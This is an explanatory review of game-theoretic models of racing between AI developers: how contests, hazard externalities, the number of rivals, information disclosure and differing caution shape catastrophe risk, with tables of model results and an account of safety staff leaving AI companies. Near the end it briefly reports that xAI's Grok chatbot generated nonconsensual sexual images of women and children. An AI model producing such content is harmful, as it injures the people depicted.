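The developer weighs this against the extra risk of catastrophe. It counts the possible loss of its own business but ignores the losses of the other two developers, which is the hazard externality. Because it counts only a third of the industry's loss, it will accept a month's delay only if the proportional gain in survival for the whole industry is three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. At the racing pace, a month's delay by all three would produce that gain, raising the chance of survival from 25% to about 27%.

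Under a common rule, which binds every competitor at once, nobody's odds of winning change and the loss of all three businesses counts. The industry should then keep slowing down until another month improves survival by only 0.25%. In general, the threshold for a racing developer is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's figures, this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%. The threshold under a common rule is just *r*.

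The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both of the forces.

| Forces at work | Threshold for a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Catastrophe risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Contest and hazard externality (racing)** | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| **Contest only** | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| **Hazard externality only** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| **Neither (common rule)** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

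The takeoff lasts 18 months under racing and 69 months under the common rule, which lowers catastrophe risk by 69 percentage points. The contest's share of this reduction depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers risk by 63 points, or 91% of the total, and removing the externality then lowers it by the other 6. Removing the externality first lowers risk by 42 points, which leaves 27 points, or 39%, for the contest. Averaging the two orders attributes about 65% of the reduction to the contest.

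The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as much benefit from waiting, so the contest adds 7.5 points to its threshold instead of 2.5. The result therefore can't be neatly divided between the two forces. A policy that greatly weakened either one would do a lot of good in this scenario.

In Gan's model, if every developer immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and each would take full account of the dangers of advancing their shared frontier. They would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, companies can keep their best work private, and a delay of a few months in publishing restores some of the head start. Publication would also help foreign rivals, an effect Gan leaves out.

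### How far to trust the numbers

Gan calls the figures illustrative. The 18 months, the 50% research share and the 75% risk under racing are inputs, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three developers would race at that pace. The model therefore cannot show that real companies race this hard. It does estimate how much they would gain by slowing down together, based on the further assumption that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

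The 75% estimate of the risk at full speed comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that risk were 25%, the common rule would lower it to about 4%, and the contest would explain 44% of the gap on average, so the hazard externality would be the larger cause. If it were below about 12%, Gan's explanation of the 50% research share would fail, because impatience and the externality alone would push developers past 50%. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10% for the risk of a catastrophe. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, which is presumably more dangerous than the average future, but they make the contest's large share in the main scenario seem less certain.

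A takeoff of 69 months may also require more patience than any industry could sustain. If the common rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best rule would lead to a takeoff of 30 months and a 47% risk, which is much lower than 75% but still close to even odds.

Gan's common rule maximises the value of the three companies and leaves out the public. Including everyone else's deaths and losses would make the hazard externality much larger and favour going more slowly, though the cures and cheaper services that people would have to wait for would favour going faster. The contest accounts for 65% of the problem among the companies, but it would probably account for a smaller share of the problem for society.

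### What one company can achieve alone

If one of Gan's three developers slows to the common rule's pace and the other two remain free to choose, those two cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The catastrophe risk then falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint has a similar relative effect. If one developer cuts its share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

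The rivals slow down a little because each now has almost an even chance of winning the prize, up from one in three. Each therefore has more to lose from a catastrophe, and another month's lead increases its expected winnings by a smaller proportion. But they still have to beat each other, and the restrained company would finish more than three years behind them.

This gives some support to Anthropic's apparent position that it will adopt pacing only if the rest of the industry does. But cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 18 percentage points would benefit the public enormously, even if the company that did it lost the race. A company that cared enough about outsiders could rationally slow down alone.

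In the model, an unenforced pledge to slow down together would collapse, because each developer would gain by speeding up again from the common rule's pace.

### Ord's objection

In the unpublished paper *AI races*, Ord argues that companies are unlikely to end up in a race to the bottom on safety. The public summary is an AI-generated abstract in an online bibliography, so its details may be inaccurate. According to the abstract, a developer that cuts safety to get ahead may end up with a disaster or with the other developer in control, and all parties have better options. They could draw lots to decide who drops out, or choose between outcomes at random in some other way. They could also enforce an agreement on one part of the problem, such as publishing safety research.

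*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model of Armstrong and colleagues to analyse another such option, in which all the competitors pledge that the winner will give much of any extremely large profit to good causes. Losing then matters much less to the companies, so they have less reason to skimp on safety.

The table applies some of these options to the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8. The last row assumes that both companies value the donated money at 60% of what it would be worth to them as winners.

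| Arrangement | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Both race** | 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| **The follower drops out** | 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| **A coin toss decides who drops out** | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **The winner donates five sixths of the prize** | 0% | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Every alternative is better for both companies than racing. In the last row, coming second is worth 0.53 and winning safely is worth 0.67, so overtaking gains too little to justify the extra risk. Bova and colleagues found that companies are more willing to join such a pledge when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from ending it.

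However, a better outcome may not be stable. The loser of the coin toss would be tempted to go back to work in secret, because it could still win at a safety level just under 0.8. A company that had just won the race might have the power to disrupt the court proceedings meant to make it pay. The companies need a way to make their promises binding, and they don't have one in a race to the bottom.

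Dropping out is the exception, because the follower can do it without anyone else's promise. The follower gets 0.2 by leaving and 0.05 by racing, so it should leave if it can do so visibly and irreversibly before the leader settles on a safety level. The argument is even stronger when two companies are exactly tied, because the formula then gives a safety level of zero and certain disaster, and either company would gain by leaving. Ord is persuasive about this extreme case, since it is hard to believe that two well-informed companies would race to certain disaster when one of them could stop. He is less persuasive about the 75% risk, because the leader gets 0.25 by staying and only 0.2 by leaving.

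*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities, is not a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. According to the paper, supporters of racing describe it that way because they exaggerate the benefits of winning and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If the paper is right, companies may be racing because they have misread their own interests. AI Impacts, a research group, calls this possibility a "Trojan horse race", in which groups hurry to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can get one.

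### The assumptions that decide the dispute

Whether it makes sense to race depends largely on whether there is one winner. The blog essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that being two years behind in AI usually means having slightly worse AI, as with military aircraft. An exception would be a threshold beyond which an AI system rapidly improved itself and left everybody else behind. Its author doubts that anyone could control such a system, in which case winning the race would bring no benefit. Developers that expect AI to build its own successors have more reason to believe in a threshold, and some may think they could stay in control after crossing it.

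In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe depends on how decisive the contest is. If it were half as decisive, so that a lead counted for less, developers would devote 8% of their computing power to capability research instead of 50%, and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as decisive, they would devote 95% and the risk would be 81%. Since the value of being first in AI is uncertain, nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. In a market with several lasting leaders, any of them could cause a disaster, whereas Armstrong and colleagues count only the first system.

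Both models also assume a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. In the older one, each unit of safety gained means a unit of speed lost. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, objects that the pressure to release new AI models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, which help make AI systems behave as intended. This is plausible for everyday reliability, because a model that follows instructions is a better product. Some precautions therefore don't slow a company down, and even a company that cared only about winning would take them. But other precautions, such as testing a finished model for another month, still delay its release.

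More productive safety research can also tempt developers to go faster. In Gan's model, a 25% rise in its productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept to their old speed. Instead, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66%. Competition therefore cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

Finally, both models assume that companies choose once, while real companies can watch each other and change course. This helps Ord's case, since a company can make a small concession and withdraw it if its rivals don't respond. A company may also become more careful as danger gets closer. But repeated choices can also let a race to the bottom unfold gradually, as Armstrong and colleagues point out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can reset their speed at every date. They found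 that lasting restraint fails when the hazard is low, while a higher hazard, faster progress on safety and more patient firms all favour pacing.

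## Do more rivals, or better-informed rivals, raise the risk?

So far the number of competitors has mostly been fixed, and each has usually known how strong the others are. Governments can influence both, through merger rules that affect how many companies race and disclosure rules that affect how much they learn about each other.

### Splitting resources among more companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely if it does. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies moves some of it from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

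A hypothetical race with the same features shows why. The first company to reach AGI gains $100 billion if the system is safe, and its rivals get nothing. A catastrophe costs every company $100 billion, whoever causes it. The chance that a company's AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share of its budget that it spends on speed, so a company that spends a quarter on speed runs a 25% risk. Companies discount future gains and losses by 5% a year. If a company spent its whole budget on speed, it would take an average of ten years to reach AGI with a small budget and two years with a budget five times as large.

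The table gives the chance of a catastrophe when AGI arrives, if each company chooses the best split for itself.

| Companies | Small budget each | Large budget each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | 21% | 14% |
| **2** | 23% | 21% |
| **3** | 25% | 25% |
| **5** | 27% | 28% |

Splitting one large budget into five small ones raises the risk from 14% to 27% and cuts the average wait for AGI from 14 years to 7. As in Gan's model, the contest and the hazard externality both push companies with rivals to move faster. A lone company faces neither pressure but still takes some risk because it is impatient.

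### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, below which companies expect to gain from AGI and above which they expect to lose but race anyway.

In the example, the critical size is three companies, where the expected gain and loss cancel out. Two companies with small budgets each have an even chance of winning, so AGI is worth about $15 billion to each of them on average (77% of $50 billion, minus 23% of $100 billion). With five, each company can expect only a fifth of the prize but still bears the full cost of a catastrophe, so each loses about $13 billion on average when AGI arrives and would prefer that nobody built it.

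A company that dropped out would do even worse. The other four would still run a 26% risk, so the company that left would lose $26 billion on average when one of them reached AGI, with no chance of the prize. AGI would take somewhat longer to arrive, but the delay would not make up for that loss. Dziuda says in an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is another possible reason executives might sincerely fear AGI and race anyway.

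Larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk when the number of companies is below the critical size and raise it when the number is above. With one or two companies in the example, AGI is a good bet, so impatience gives them a reason to hurry. Larger budgets leave less to gain from hurrying, so companies can spend a larger share on safety. With five companies, AGI is a bad bet that each would like to postpone, so impatience gives them a reason to hold back. But if all five have large budgets, one of them will reach AGI soon whatever any single company does. Holding back then delays AGI by less, so each company spends a larger share on trying to win.

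This reasoning assumes that safety depends on the share of the budget spent on it. If a fixed sum were enough to make AGI safe, larger budgets would help in more cases.

In the example, the critical number of companies is two plus the ratio of the prize to the loss. It would be six if the prize were four times the loss, and just over two if the loss were much larger than the prize. Nobody knows the real figures, so it is hard to say whether the five American companies are above or below the critical number.

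### Mergers, resource limits and a public developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, regulation of resources, binding commitments to caution and a cautious public developer can each make society better off in some circumstances.

A merger removes a rival and gives the merged company a larger budget. Below the critical size, both effects reduce the risk. Above it, the larger budget raises the risk while having fewer rivals lowers it, but the merger still reduces the risk overall if total resources stay the same.

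Gan also finds that more companies mean more risk, even though each has its own computing power and a new entrant takes nothing from the others. The risk is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. With three companies, a common limit on speed lowers the risk to 6%, so a merger that lowers it only to 53% looks like a poor substitute. More rivals are not worse in every model, since Polborn has another in which the risk is highest with two.

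A cap on computing power would delay AGI no matter how many companies are competing. In a crowded industry it would also make AGI safer, but with only one or two companies it could make AGI more dangerous by leaving them less computing power for safety work. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors before supporting those that remain, because supporting a crowded industry would increase the danger.

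A public developer could offer a safer route to AGI and also encourage private companies to be more careful. Suppose it replaces one of the three companies with small budgets in the example and spends only 10% of its budget on speed. The two private companies then cut the share they spend on speed from 25% to 24%, and the overall risk falls from 25% to 21%. If it instead joins two companies, they raise their share slightly, from 23% to 24%, because they have another rival. The overall risk still falls from 23% to 21%, since the safer public developer sometimes wins.

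However, the public developer wins only about one time in six, which limits how much safety it can add. It could do more by promising to share its system, because the private companies would then lose less if it won. It would also have to stay cautious under pressure from voters or foreign rivals, which the example assumes. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Switzerland is pursuing a similar model.

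### The case for competition

Competition often lowers prices and encourages innovation, as Dziuda accepts. The extra risk in these models is a prediction, but nobody has measured it.

Several independent developers also disperse power. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that concentrated market power in AI affects how well the American government can guide private development. A single developer might be easier to inspect, but it would be harder to punish if the government depended on its systems. The models of racing leave this out, because they count a monopolist's safe victory as a good result however it uses its power. Concentration can also make ordinary failures worse. If hospitals and banks all relied on a few AI systems, a fault in one could disrupt many of them at once.

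*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists six reports by the Portuguese, French, British and Japanese competition authorities on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. None of the reports systematically examined how competition affects safety. Choi and colleagues suggest that the authorities may see safety as outside their job, or may be more concerned about keeping up with other countries.

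In their own model, competition can lead companies to release too early or wait too long. Two companies each choose between releasing a system now and running a limited trial first. A company that releases first gains a larger share of the market. If the system proves unsafe, the company can withdraw it, so releasing early is also a way to learn about the danger.

A head start matters most if both systems turn out to be safe, since otherwise at most one company has a product to sell. Both are more likely to be safe when the companies use similar technology. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, both are safe 64% of the time when their risks are independent, and 80% of the time when the two are always safe or unsafe together. Companies with similar technology therefore have more reason to rush.

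But similar companies can also learn more from each other's releases. If limited trials reveal little, each may wait for the other to go first, even though a single owner of both systems would have released them immediately. This result depends on companies being able to withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, so it gives little reassurance about an irreversible catastrophe.

Qi (2026), in the preliminary paper *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, finds only pressure to release early. If the first company to release gets 60% of the market, a company would rather release first with a product worth two thirds as much as a fully developed one than release the fully developed one second. If the first company gets 75%, it would settle for a product worth one third as much. Qi argues that each additional company strengthens the incentive to release early, and calls the resulting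 conflict between antitrust and safety a "concentration paradox".

The conflict is only partial. Competition authorities already worry about some first-mover advantages, such as switching costs and data from early users, because these keep new companies out. A rule that made it easier to move data and personal settings to another supplier could help new companies and weaken the reason to rush. Choi and colleagues agree that smaller first-mover advantages would help, but they doubt that governments have many ways to reduce them. Gan suggests another compromise, in which competition law distinguishes agreements on safety standards or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output.

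### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make a race more dangerous. In the earlier example, two teams with an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities between 0 and 2 know each other's capabilities, and the average risk of disaster is 35%. If each team knew only its own capability, the risk would be 27%. If neither knew even its own, both would take full precautions.

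When capabilities are secret, weak teams take the biggest risks, so the worst case is a race between two weak teams. The worst case when capabilities are public is a race between two nearly equal teams, which is much more common. The capabilities of two randomly chosen teams differ by less than a tenth of the range 19% of the time, while both teams are in the weakest tenth only 1% of the time.

However, making capabilities public sometimes lowers the risk. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, most teams are weak enough to take large risks, and the risk is 63% when capabilities are secret and 59% when they are public.

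The model also leaves no room for luck, since the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck by giving competitor *i* a probability of winning of

e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ)),

where *k* is a competitor's score (capability minus safety) and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 5, a lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning. If *m* is 10, the same lead gives 73%. As *m* rises without limit, luck disappears.

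Suppose two companies with an enmity of 0.8 do not know how their capabilities compare, then find out through a leak. If they are far apart, the weaker company is unlikely to catch up by skipping tests, so the stronger one can be careful. If they are level, a small cut in safety could decide the race, so both cut corners. The table shows the chance of disaster after the leak, calculated from the equations in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

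| Decisiveness (*m*) | Companies are level | One leads by 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **5** | 50% | 12% |
| **10** | 75% | 18% |
| **No luck** | 100% | 0% |

Two evenly matched companies each choose a safety level of 2/(*em*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity and *m* is decisiveness. Halving decisiveness therefore doubles their precautions, up to that maximum, and makes it much less dangerous for them to learn that the race is close. The risk under secrecy falls more slowly, because a weak company that cannot see its rival never learns that it is too far behind to win and so keeps taking risks.

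Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44. Making capabilities public raised the risk when *m* was above about 6 and lowered it when *m* was below that. When *m* is 6, a capability lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

The simulation treats every capability in the range as equally likely, so rivals are often far apart. In an industry where the leaders are nearly level, disclosure would seldom reassure anyone, and secrecy would look better than the simulation suggests.

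### Evidence from earlier races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with Cold War examples. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet programme was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four, but it still built more than 1,000 by 1965. Reliable information might have prevented some of the buildup.

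The Soviet Union's public launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 had the opposite effect. It revealed that the race was close, and the United States, which had not been hurrying, launched its first satellite four months later.

These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they do not test the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and each has other explanations. The missile build-up continued after the Americans discovered their mistake, which suggests that bad information was not its only cause.

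### How decisive is a lead in AI?

An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), applies the model to AI. If companies can reach transformative AI by running known methods on more computing power, the company with the most computing power will probably win. The race is then highly decisive, and hiding capabilities could reduce the risk. If progress depends on finding new methods, a weaker company may get lucky, and openness is more likely to help. In this model, unpredictable progress gives companies less reason to sacrifice safety, because the sacrifice is less likely to win them the race.

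Whether a lead is decisive also depends on how long it lasts. RAND warns that governments may overreact to temporary leads or underestimate the conditions that make early advantages permanent. A lead of a few months could become lasting if AI builds its own successors, but it may be worth little if rivals can copy the leader's methods in that time.

The losers' precautions also matter if their systems can cause a disaster. In the version where neither company knows its own capability, an enmity of 0.8 makes both companies 40% less careful if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's. Each company's own precautions then protect it less, and it relies partly on its rival's.

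### Which information to share

A rule can require a company to report a dangerous flaw to the people who must repair it without requiring it to publish its model's test scores. Even then, a public warning may reveal that the company is ahead, as Ding shows. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel makes each public warning much less likely to speed up a rival. Ding assumes the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large to overcome, news of it would discourage the rival, much as it does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

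*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the danger is high relative to profits, companies want to stop only if their rivals do. If they cannot reliably tell whether their rivals have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will quit first. Secret progress also makes it more tempting to break an agreement to slow down, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. So even in a highly decisive race, where publishing capabilities may be dangerous, companies may benefit from confidential checks on whether everyone has slowed down.

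### How the models compare

The models disagree less about the number of rivals than about information. A dash means that the model does not address the question.

| Model | Main assumptions | Effect of more rivals | Effect of more information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues** | Companies split resources between speed and safety | Raises risk if total resources are fixed | — |
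| **Gan** | Each company has its own computing power; all share the danger | Raises risk in the main scenarios | Lowers risk if all capability findings are published at once |
| **Choi and colleagues** | Two companies; unsafe systems can be withdrawn | Competition causes haste or excessive waiting | Learning from a rival's release can encourage waiting |
| **Qi** | The first release wins a larger market share; quality improves with time | Leads to earlier, less safe releases | — |
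| **Armstrong and colleagues** | The highest score always wins; only the winner can cause a disaster | Usually raises risk | Raises risk if capabilities vary widely and enmity is high |
| **Emery-Xu and colleagues** | Two competitors; luck affects who wins | — | Knowing the rival's capability raises risk in highly decisive races and lowers it in others |
| **Ding** | A safety warning also hints at progress; the rival can catch up | — | Can speed up the rival, but also helps others repair the flaw |

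## Do the least cautious developers set the pace?

Adding a rival also changes who is in the race. In the models so far, companies mostly share the same view of the danger and the same desire to win. Real developers differ on both, and a newcomer may be more optimistic about the danger or more eager to win than anyone already competing. Such a company could set the pace because of honest mistakes, strong preferences, imitation, or the choices of founders, staff and investors.

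### One optimist is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the least cautious can prevail even if nobody is selfish. Suppose five developers each consider a risky project, such as letting an AI system design its own successor. The project's true value to the world is −1, whoever carries it out, but nobody knows this. Each developer estimates the value separately, with a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero.

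A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile. With five developers, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%. With ten developers, it rises to 82%. In general, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is one developer's chance of misjudging the project and *N* is the number of developers.

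Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The developers' estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic developer decides whether the project goes ahead. If the five voted instead, a majority would wrongly approve the project only 3% of the time.

If better evidence halved the size of the developers' errors, the chance that one of them went ahead would fall from 58% to 11%. The calculation also assumes that their errors are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the original 58% would be closer to 16%.

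A developer can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if all the others hold back, which would suggest that they saw something worrying, so it should require a higher estimate of the project's value before it acts. For projects that are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 with two developers and about 1 with four. If four developers all use a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one starts the harmful project falls from 50% to 9%. A project worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time, because it needs only one supporter.

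Developers can misjudge their rivals as well as the technology. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction and decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues about his idea, which started Britain's project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

The curse works in reverse when every party has to agree. If a pact to slow down were worth +1 and needed all five developers, there would be a 58% chance that at least one would wrongly reject it.

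### Why everyone matches the keenest rival

Sharing evidence can correct mistakes, but developers that agree on the odds may still accept different risks. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which each company chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its AI system. A looser system is more powerful and more likely to win, but beyond some unknown point it causes a catastrophe that destroys every company. The risk depends only on the loosest system, because if that one is safe, the stricter ones are too.

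A company values a catastrophe at −1, surviving without winning at 0, and winning at π. If π is 0.1, it would accept up to one percentage point of catastrophe risk for ten points' more chance of winning. If there is no catastrophe, company *i* wins with probability

*x*ᵢ^α / (*x*₁^α + … + *x*_N^α),

where *x* is how loose each system is and α is how decisive a small advantage is.

Suppose four companies choose a looseness of 10 and a fifth chooses 8. The fifth could move up to 10 and improve its odds without adding danger, since the others have already set the risk. So it has no reason to stay at 8, even if it fears a catastrophe far more than they do. In every pure-strategy equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random), all the companies pick the same level.

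Going above the common level adds danger. The company with the highest π, meaning the one that most values winning, has the most to gain from doing so. If it has no reason to go higher, neither do the others, so the levels that can last depend only on that company.

In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to looseness and α is 30, so a system 1% looser than its only rival has a 57% chance of winning. The table gives the catastrophe risk in the safest equilibrium.

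| Companies | All value winning at 0.01 | At least one values winning at 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | 0% | 0% |
| **2** | 7% | 42% |
| **5** | 6% | 38% |
| **10** | 5% | 34% |

These figures follow from Polborn's full equilibrium condition. The simpler formula behind the paper's chart gives 32% with five companies and 21% with ten, but at those levels a company would gain by going 5% past the others.

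When five companies compete, one keen company raises the risk from 6% to 38%. The other four match it because they would lose the contest by holding back, without protecting anyone.

A company with no rivals has nobody to beat, so it takes no risk. The risk is higher with two companies than with many because a small advantage gained by taking risks is more likely to beat one competitor than nine, while a catastrophe would destroy the company however many others it also destroyed. Adding a third or fourth company therefore lowers the risk slightly if the newcomer is no more eager to win than the existing companies, but a more eager newcomer can raise the risk enormously.

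The table shows the best case. Dropping every restriction is always an equilibrium too, because one company's restrictions achieve nothing if its rivals have none.

The matching result might not hold if each system added a danger of its own, because a cautious company would then have a reason to stay stricter than its rivals. The model therefore fits a hazard like a shared tipping point better than a series of separate accidents. Polborn also accepts that companies might choose different levels of restriction if loosening restrictions cost money.

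### When cutting corners spreads

In Polborn's model, companies work out their best strategy in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that companies copy whatever has worked for others. Its model comes from evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread through a population according to their success.

In a simulated population of 100 teams, teams race in pairs for a prize. Safe teams pay for precautions. Unsafe teams work faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. Teams of a third type start safely and then copy their rival's previous move.

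The table shows a race in which the prize is worth 100, unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, and other income is too small to matter. The payoffs take into account the time that the faster teams save.

| Risk of a setback | Both safe | One unsafe, one safe | Both unsafe | What spreads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **20%** | 50 each | Unsafe 120, safe 0 | 60 each | Unsafe development, and teams gain |
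| **60%** | 50 each | Unsafe 60, safe 0 | 30 each | Unsafe development, and teams lose |
| **80%** | 50 each | Unsafe 30, safe 0 | 15 each | Safe development |

At a risk of 60%, a team that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival averages 45 if it is unsafe and 25 if it is safe. Other teams copy the unsafe ones until every team is unsafe and gets 30, although each would get 50 if all were safe.

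Unsafe development spreads when the risk is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the relative speed of unsafe teams, and it leaves the teams worse off when the risk is above 1 − 1/*s*. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the harmful range, where both conditions hold, runs from 33% to 78%. Above 67%, no team would want to be the first to cut corners among safe rivals, but unsafe development still spreads because a safe team gets nothing when it meets an unsafe one. Teams that retaliate don't prevent this in a short race, since the unsafe rival is already ahead by the time they respond. Having more teams in each race widens the harmful range because at least one is more likely to cut corners.

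If the prize is a long way off, income from ordinary products matters more, and safe teams usually do better. In that case, under Han and colleagues' settings, safe development spreads at every level of risk if customers discover unsafe work half the time and refuse to buy the product. This holds even when the risk is below 33%, where the teams would earn more if they all cut corners.

These calculations of harm cover only the effects on the teams. A 20% risk that is worthwhile for two developers could be terrible for the public, so unsafe development probably starts to harm society at a risk well below 33%.

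The frontier AI industry also has far fewer than 100 companies, and a real catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it. The model is more convincing about how habits spread, such as shortening a round of tests after a rival has done so without visible harm. This approach has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an evolutionary model fitted to people's choices reproduced the fall in unsafe behaviour at the highest level of private risk.

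### Who starts, joins and funds AI companies

The unilateralist's curse can also affect who founds a company. Suppose many capable people consider starting an AI company whose true value to the world is −1, and they estimate that value with the same errors as before. The 16% who think it worthwhile will put its value at about +0.5 on average. They would be sincere, but an investor who met only founders would hear a much more optimistic view than the whole group holds.

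Elon Musk has said that the race influenced his decision to work on AI. In June 2025, he said he had been dragging his feet on AI, then realised that it was happening whether he took part or not, and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes him in an essay on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

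The essay also claims that people who genuinely understood the threat did not start AI companies. This is conjecture, and it depends on the essay's view of what someone who understood the threat would do. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Fear alone evidently does not stop people from founding AI companies, and confidence that they can manage the danger may encourage them to do so.

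Caution can also be a reason to enter the race. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and it has presented itself as the more responsible developer ever since. If its founders were right that they were more cautious, they made developers more cautious on average but also added a competitor.

Some staff have left because of the race. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said that neither company was acting responsibly. He argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He is leaving the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly agreed with him and put the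 chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger stayed, so not everyone who shares these fears leaves.

Other departures are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. That month, CNN (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The timing suggests a connection but does not establish one. Fortune (2024) provides a clearer sign of a pattern, naming several researchers who had recently left OpenAI's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague, said resignations had decimated the group.

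Anthropic's success in attracting and keeping staff suggests that caution is not a serious handicap in hiring. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic also kept 80% of the staff in SignalFire's two-year comparison, while OpenAI kept 67%. More recent data from Zeki, which tracks moves between AI companies, show that Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers in 2025 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

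These figures do not isolate the effect of caution. A fast-growing company hires many people and has few long-serving employees who are ready to move on. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that SignalFire's researchers expected some of the movement because Anthropic was the "hot new startup". The same problem applies to the opposite case, Musk's AI company xAI. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026. The company had faced a worldwide backlash because its Grok chatbot generated sexual images of women and children without consent, but that does not show that the founders left over safety.

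Even if cautious staff move to a more cautious company, the industry may not become safer. In Polborn's example, two companies that each value winning at 0.05 face a catastrophe risk of 27%. If cautious employees leave one for the other, and the companies then value winning at 0.09 and 0.01, the average is unchanged but the risk rises to 39%, because the company that values winning more sets the level of risk for both. The cautious staff might have done more good by staying to argue. This assumes that employees can influence their employer, and Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's decision to stay don't settle whether they can.

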